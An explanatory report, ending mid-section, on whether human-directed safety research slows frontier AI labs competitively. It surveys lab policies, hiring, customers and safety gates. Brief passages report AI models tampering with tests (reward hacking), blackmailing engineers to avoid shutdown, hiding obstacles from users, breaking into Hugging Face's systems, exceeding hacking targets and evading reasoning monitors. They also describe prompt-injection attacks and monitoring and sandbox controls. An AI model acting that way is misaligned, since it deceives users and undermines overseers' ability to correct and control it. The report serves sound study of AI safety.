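# Does slower, human-directed safety research cost a frontier AI lab its competitive position?

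## What is human-directed safety research, and how could it cost a lab its position?

Human-directed safety research is research on the safety of AI models in which people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what follows, even if AI systems do much of the work in between. In automated safety research, AI systems also choose the questions and judge the results. The difference matters most at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. These companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and a lab that kept people in charge of safety research while its rivals automated theirs would probably finish that research later. Labs do sometimes wait for safety work, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training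 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Whether slower safety research would put a lab behind its rivals depends on when in a model's development that research is done.

### From a training run to a product

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This takes weeks or months on a large computing cluster and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving.

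The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments, such as fixing a bug in a software project. A grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of the trouble with alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend) starts with the grader. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can earn a high score by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the bug, and training then reinforces the tampering. Researchers call this reward hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed remedies that include cleaning up the training tasks and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

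Testing happens at several stages of a model's development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a timetable for evaluations as a shared element, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Labs can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, while training continues.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, often starts before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, tests alignment and watches behaviour closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale during external deployment. Internal use also has commercial value, because a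 new model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic said in November it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds and improves its successors without human intervention.

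Release to customers comes last, and a lab may release a model to a few vetted organisations well before it sells it to everyone.

### The kinds of safety work

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could help a malicious user do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied their release, defines two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, partly because that model still had several weaknesses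 that had counted against CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. No single score determines the level, so someone has to judge what the scores mean together.

An alignment assessment examines how a model tends to behave, as distinct from what it is able to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of the model in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Some of the fixed tasks check whether an agent gets around an explicit denial of access, and others check whether it hides from the user an obstacle that stopped its work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and scenarios that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so researchers have to keep rebuilding them. Anthropic first ran a live alignment assessment during training with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching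 Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the problems that surfaced was agentic misalignment, in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters, monitoring and access limits. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model behind different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations.

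Security work mainly protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it operates, from theft. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Much of this work is engineering rather than research in the ordinary sense, but it can still delay a training run.

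Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work at OpenAI to analyse models during training runs for debugging and alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much other interpretability work is not tied to a particular model, and neither is long-term research on how people might supervise systems much more capable than today's.

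### Who chooses the questions and who judges the results

Human-directed and automated research both use AI, often heavily. OpenAI, for example, has agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The research is human-directed if researchers choose the behaviours to look for, read what the agents find and decide whether it reveals a real problem, even if machines run nearly all the tests. It becomes automated once the agents also choose the behaviours and decide whether the evidence shows a problem. Using an AI grader to score thousands of transcripts does not change the classification as long as people write the scoring rules and interpret the totals.

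Some arrangements are hard to classify as human-directed or not. A researcher who approves a model's list of questions without much thought about what it leaves out directs the work mostly in name. OpenAI's proposals for reinforcement learning mix human and machine effort within individual tasks. AI agents and people would both clean the training data, and a monitoring system could pause a run automatically while alerting a person on call.

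A lab might accept slower research because of what could go wrong without people in charge. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that models that build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a flawed model also judged the safety research on its successor, people at the lab would have one fewer chance to notice the flaw.

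### The argument in four links

The argument that human direction costs a lab its position has four links:

1. Human direction slows safety research.
2. Safety results therefore come later.
3. Late results hold up training, internal use or release.
4. The hold-up loses the lab competitive position.

If any link fails, the lab does not lose its position, at least by this route. The first link is a premise here. The size of the slowdown is disputed. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and credited AI with much of the gain, according to WPXI. Anthropic, in its September card for Opus 5.5, reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

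A lab can get results from slow research on time by starting earlier or assigning more people. Mathur reported that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards during 2026, then began to move more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams. A lab that gets its safety results on time by moving staff loses the work those people were doing to make its models more capable.

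A late safety result delays a lab only if development has a gate, a point that a model may pass only once a stated safety result is available. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated step. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the rules, so the paper alone does not show how often a run would stop. Any gate is more likely to cause delays when models are built faster. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that new models could arrive so quickly that it would lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported.

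For safety research to cost a lab its position, the delay it causes must also hurt the lab commercially. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News. In its prospectus, the company similarly warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Neither statement measures the harm. Companies that sell shares to the public routinely list many risks, and Amodei made his remark in an essay calling for industry-wide rules, a case that is stronger if acting alone puts a lab at a disadvantage. The loss also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Two months before the November essay, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that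 a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for alignment work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link in it. Someone who accepts the premise about speed, and is 70 per cent sure of each of the three remaining links given the ones before it, should be only about 34 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The links can also hold only in part. A study that takes two months longer might deliver its result one month late and delay a release by a week, which few customers would notice.

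### What a lab has to lose

Competitive position here means how a lab compares with its rivals in the capability of its models, its revenue and customers, and its ability to hire.

A capability lead is naturally measured in time, as how long a rival would need to produce an equally capable model. Amodei puts the usual gap between American companies at no more than a few months, and the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI. On those figures, a delay of several weeks takes up a noticeable part of a lead, but a delay of several days does not. Two measures of the same gap may disagree, however, because a lab can be ahead in coding while behind in mathematics.

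Revenue and customers loosely follow capability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. He considered this weak growth for the company and attributed it largely to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. He also noted complaints about data retention in one product and claims of a seasonal dip, either of which would make the link between model quality and sales less clear.

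Hiring covers recruiting and retaining researchers and engineers. It changes more slowly than sales and is harder to observe from outside, but the other two depend on it.

Labs that care about safety also treat their competitive position as a way to advance it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that the world is better off if the company stays at the frontier, where it can do empirical safety research and has a platform to call for regulation, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. On that view, a lab that fell behind because its safety research was slow would also be less able to do that research.

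### A route without a gate

Slow safety research could also weaken a lab's competitive position even if it never delayed a model. If the research attracts staff or customers or improves the product, a lab with less of it to offer would be less attractive.

Amodei has long argued that it does the first two. He calls the result a race to the top, in which competition pushes labs to match each other's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm, without figures, and it concerns practices in general more than the speed of research.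 The effect on recruiting may even favour the slower lab, if researchers would rather work where people still direct the safety work.

The effect of safety research on the product is easier to trace. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.1 also block some harmless requests, though Anthropic reported that it had reduced these false alarms since the launch of Fable 5. Each false alarm that research removes lets a paying customer use the model for something it had wrongly refused. Alignment research also affects quality more broadly, since an agent that hides its failures from users is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. The team described on Anthropic's *Alignment* page develops the methods and data used to train Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest.

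It is less clear how much of this advantage a lab can keep. In Amodei's account of the race to the top, labs publish their safety techniques so that others can adopt them. A rival can then learn a technique from the paper without doing the research, so a lab that would have taken a few months longer to discover it may start using it only a few weeks later.

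## Do AI labs compete on safety research at all?

Labs compete on safety, but far less than on capability. They compete mainly on safety results that recruits and customers can see. They publish their safety scores alongside their rivals' scores, and they hire one another's alignment researchers. Little evidence connects this competition to the speed of a lab's safety research, which human direction would reduce.

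### Hiring

Amodei thinks recruits influence rival labs when they tell them why they chose Anthropic. He compares this influence to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate choices that nobody coordinates, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that the recruits' answers may lead rivals to overestimate how much a responsible practice matters to recruits in general. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, and praising such a practice is an easy way to do that.

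Anthropic attracts people from its rivals. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, analysed tech hiring and found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind, Google's AI lab, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. DeepMind nonetheless kept 78 per cent of the people it had hired over the previous two years, almost the same share as Anthropic (80 per cent) and more than OpenAI (67 per cent).

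More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two for each one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

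Much of that gap reflects differences in growth. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent. Even if people liked working at the two labs equally well and each lab lost a tenth of its staff every year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people for each departure and DeepMind about four.

The reasons people gave for leaving DeepMind had little to do with safety. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, but 21 per cent went to Meta.

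Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind also lost some appeal when it tightened its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that staff found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The hiring data do not show whether researchers put off by these rules would also favour a lab where people still direct the safety work.

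Safety specialists are the group most likely to choose an employer for its safety work. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, noted that Anthropic was still hiring alignment researchers away from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. But automation also attracts some researchers. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the AI start-up she co-founded, in the summer of 2026. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A lab that insisted on keeping people in charge might gain some researchers and lose others.

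### Customers

In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked companies why they had switched to a new language model. The most common reason was security and safety (46 per cent), followed by price (44 per cent), performance (42 per cent) and expanded capabilities (41 per cent), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). The gaps are small, and the top category combines safety with data security, such as preventing leaks of confidential files, which has little to do with alignment research. Menlo itself linked some of Anthropic's gains to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it was the best model available.

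The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, reached a similar view of why Anthropic was growing. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the firm's survey of 100 senior managers at large companies. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, which the managers attributed to rapid gains in capability. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using one of its most advanced models. Wang and colleagues concluded that "R&D is customer acquisition", meaning that better models bring in buyers.

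Trust did affect one choice in the a16z survey. More than a third of the companies preferred closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, citing data security as one reason. That preference helps both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives neither an edge over the other. But 81 per cent of the companies were using or testing at least three model families, so most buyers could move work away from a lab whose agents misbehaved.

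Surveys of actual use also suggest that adoption depends mostly on capability. Enterprise Technology Research found that the share of companies using Claude and planning to keep it rose from 21 to 48 per cent in a year, according to SaaStr, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The research firm attributed much of the rise to coding assistants.

Some customers say they chose an AI provider because of safety. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that had given Claude to 2,500 developers, told VentureBeat that Anthropic put far more weight on safety and security than other AI developers did. According to VKTR, 1.5 million people switched from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had refused on safety grounds. That number is hard to check, and those users were reacting to a decision about military work, which had nothing to do with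 the pace of safety research.

Labs also compete for customers by publishing safety comparisons with their rivals, especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of the user. This matters to companies that give agents access to their email or payment systems. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a comparison that Anthropic published in July. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Even a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1 per cent) than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

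Within a week of Schneier's post, OpenAI had added prompt-injection results to its system card for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the success rate of prompt injections over 15 attempts had fallen from 27.0 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The sequence fits the race to the top, though OpenAI may have planned its tests long before the post.

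Anthropic put Sol at 20.0 per cent and OpenAI put it at 27.0 per cent, so a buyer cannot safely compare Astra's 8.5 per cent with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent. OpenAI took its figure from 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that had also tested an earlier Claude model. In that earlier test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attacker with ten attempts got through Claude Opus 4.5's defences 33.6 per cent of the time, but the model still did better than its competitors from Google and OpenAI.

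OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models with rivals on different tests, and each company's model came first on the test that company chose. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". It reported that Astra caused misaligned outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases on an internal test of computer use, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran the models in the same generic setup, without the extra protections its customers normally get.

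The announcement also gives a rough idea of how much safety counts in a launch. OpenAI listed more than 30 capability results and six alignment results, and it gave competitors' scores for only one of the six.

### Reputation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, runs the *AI Safety Index*, a scorecard meant to make safety matter to a company's reputation. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put pressure on companies whose commercial incentives favour profit over safety.

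Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

There is no sign in the hiring data that a low safety grade hurts a lab. Anthropic finished first in the Index and Mistral last, yet Nolan named them as the two labs that gained most from DeepMind's shrinking share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI and DeepMind received the same grade, but their hiring went in different directions. Grades might still matter to regulators or particular customers, but no one seems to have measured such an effect.

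The reviewers' advice also shows how little the grades depend on the pace of research. They thought a company could, with fairly modest effort, make improvements such as publishing a full safety framework, setting measurable thresholds and protecting whistleblowers, none of which requires faster safety research.

The prospect of a bad grade also did not keep the leading labs to their promises about pausing. The panel found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did.

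### Why safety findings give little lasting advantage

Labs guard many of the details of how they make models more capable, but they often publish their safety techniques. The most successful alignment technique so far, reinforcement learning from human feedback, spread this way. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, then at OpenAI, published an early version together in 2017 in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues). Anthropic, founded later, trained its own models with the method.

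In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would work. They published the results that August, each under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Both labs thus published favourable findings about a competitor and learned of faults in their own models.

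Copying a safety method still takes work. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates prompt injections. OpenAI trains its models on these attacks so that they learn to resist them. A rival can adopt the idea from that description, but it would have to build its own attacker and generate its own attacks. The lab that thought of the method first probably keeps a lead of some months.

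Labs also do not share everything. DeepMind's embargo covers papers that might help competitors, and some of the most useful safety findings may be held back because work on product weaknesses is difficult to publish. Commercial secrecy has limited outside scrutiny too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, but Mowshowitz wrote in November that the evaluators were not getting all of it, partly because the labs were protecting intellectual property.

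A slower lab would have less to copy if the rivals that automated their safety research also published less of it.

### Safety research that improves the product

The clearest example of safety research that improved a product is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, often ignored what users asked for because it had learned only to continue text. OpenAI first trained it on answers written by people. The researchers then had people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning.

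Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Alignment work had therefore done more for users than making the model over 100 times larger. The human-feedback stage for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT also shows how hard it can be to separate safety from ordinary product improvement. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for passing off capability gains as safety gains. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely safety test results followed that score across many models. Many safety tests followed it closely, including one that checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a lab could expect to improve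 on them simply by building a more capable model. Other measures, such as tests of social bias, had little connection with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers argued that safety work should concentrate on properties that do not improve as models become more capable.

OpenAI's claims for Astra raise the same question. To test whether the model could work without doing damage, OpenAI put it in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely. In the system card, OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data, fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for Astra. It measured those rates without its confirmation policy, which instructs the agent when to stop and ask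 the user. Users get the policy by default, and the improvement is smaller with it.

| Outcome in simulated workplaces | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

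For Sol, the written policy alone removed more than half of the misaligned outcomes. Customers still benefit from the new model's better alignment, since an agent that makes fewer unauthorised payments can do more work unsupervised. But a lab whose alignment research ran late could recover a good part of that benefit by telling its existing model to ask the user first, although this would interrupt the user more often.

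Capability alone does not explain these results. Sol was the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, but it did worse in the simulated workplaces (18.8 per cent) than Terra (13.5 per cent). On Anthropic's prompt-injection test, the more capable models did better, with attackers succeeding against Sol 20.0 per cent of the time, Terra 30.4 per cent and Luna 43.9 per cent. Deliberate alignment work may therefore matter more for careful handling of other people's money and data than for resisting hidden instructions, although three models are too few to settle it.

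Fast safety research had some value in the Astra launch. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack computers outside its assigned target. By 3 September it could announce that Sol had gone outside its target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. A lab that needed several more months to design the test and judge the results would have launched without that claim. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that finding no failures in such a test does not show that a model will respect every boundary.

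Customers do not see every kind of safety progress, however. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told the model to evade their monitors, it sometimes could. Few customers would notice this while using the product, whereas they would notice an unauthorised payment at once. OpenAI responded in part by also monitoring Astra's work for outside users. It said this took significant computing power, and the monitoring can interrupt legitimate tasks. Labs have less commercial incentive to research better monitoring than to research alignment improvements that users notice, so a lab that did monitoring research slowly would lose fewer sales.

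### Whether safety is only a selling point

Critics accept that labs talk about safety to win business but doubt that this competition makes anyone much safer. Amodei concedes that although the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can pull others along more forcefully, a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes its rivals race too, and the safety standard it pulls them towards is still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can pull others along from behind, though less powerfully. If that is right, a lab that fell slightly behind because people direct its safety research would keep much of its influence over the others.

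Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but says it "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to go public while calling for a slowdown. He argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also expects evaluators who work inside a lab for a fraction of what its employees earn to eventually apply for jobs there.

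Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed those decisions closely, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, fears that the established labs could form a "safety cartel". He told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the labs' views on safety are sincere, but that the companies have weak defences against cheaper competitors. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, found the timing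 of the calls for a slowdown suspicious because Chinese open models were then undercutting American labs on price. She thinks the labs have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

If von Thun is right, safety could have considerable commercial value even without new research. Rules based on what the established labs already do would cost those labs little and newcomers much more. A lab with human-directed research would benefit as much as one that had automated it, provided it already had the required tests and staff.

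The labs deny that they want to protect themselves in this way. Amodei has asked for federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A cartel would have little reason to ask for either. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at OpenAI, told British MPs that the company was "not racing to the bottom" and pointed to its decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. A lab gives up more by scrapping a release than by publishing a favourable chart, though OpenAI was also using the decision to improve its reputation when it cited it to Parliament.

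## Which safety results must a lab have before it trains, uses or releases a model?

By the end of 2026 OpenAI had set conditions for proceeding at every stage of development, from large training runs to release. Anthropic dropped its strictest written rule in February and came to rely more on its leaders' judgement, although it adopted new conditions for training in November. At both companies senior staff decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the company can rewrite its own rules. American law mostly requires labs to publish and report.

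### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous models are in its Preparedness Framework, which it overhauled in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the areas it covers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, or Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, so a High result can hold up a release. A Critical model also needs them during development, so a Critical result can hold up training as well.

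Deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, after combining its own tests with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased Astra model. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

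Inconclusive tests can delay a model as much as bad results, because uncertainty counts against the model. The longer evaluators took to reach a conclusion, the longer the lab would work under the stricter rules. But OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. A paused activity could resume once it met the new security rules, so engineers could end much of the delay without waiting for the evaluators.

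OpenAI also separates the tests that count towards a level from those that do not. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, links one group of biology tests to the High level and another to the Critical level, and labels a third group as additional and informational. A late result from the third group would presumably not delay a decision.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong.

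### OpenAI's conditions for training

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the early safety frameworks focused on the risks of deploying finished models. He now wants labs to examine what happens while a model is still in development, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set conditions for training models and announced them in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

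Some of these conditions concern security. At OpenAI, any job that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox, with the strictest rules for Astra and for models used in cybersecurity work. Many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to the new systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, which shortened the wait for results that other work depended on. By November it was training its frontier models with no live connection to the internet.

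OpenAI also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

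Slow human judgement leads directly to a pause at this gate. But the pause might last only until someone has read the transcript, and a lab can shorten it by putting more people on call.

Alignment is the condition that depends most on research. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models and tested their behaviour. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell how long a given study would delay a run.

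### Safety cases

OpenAI wants to turn this evidence into a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers have long written such cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so someone must decide which risks are acceptable.

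In OpenAI's September guidelines, the safety case for a reinforcement learning run covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express described several of the proposed checks:

- Labs should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which the run must stop.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.
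- Labs should use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes, then close the gaps they find.

Some of these checks are quick to repeat once a team has built them. Others depend on unfinished research, particularly on how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include a head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to start the safety work early, which would reduce the delay from slow research.

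OpenAI has adopted part of this. Altman said the company now prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release. Mowshowitz did not know whether the full scheme would be enough. But he thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

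### Reviews between stages

In November OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

One protection can therefore partly make up for another. A lab whose alignment research was running late could still use a model for some purposes by keeping it in a tighter sandbox. A tight sandbox is harder to maintain after release, because customers want a model that can reach their files and tools. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said the company sets a particularly high bar for alignment when it releases a model to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

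OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but it has not promised that the group will examine every decision. It also acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases, though it did not say by how much.

### Anthropic's policy after the pause pledge

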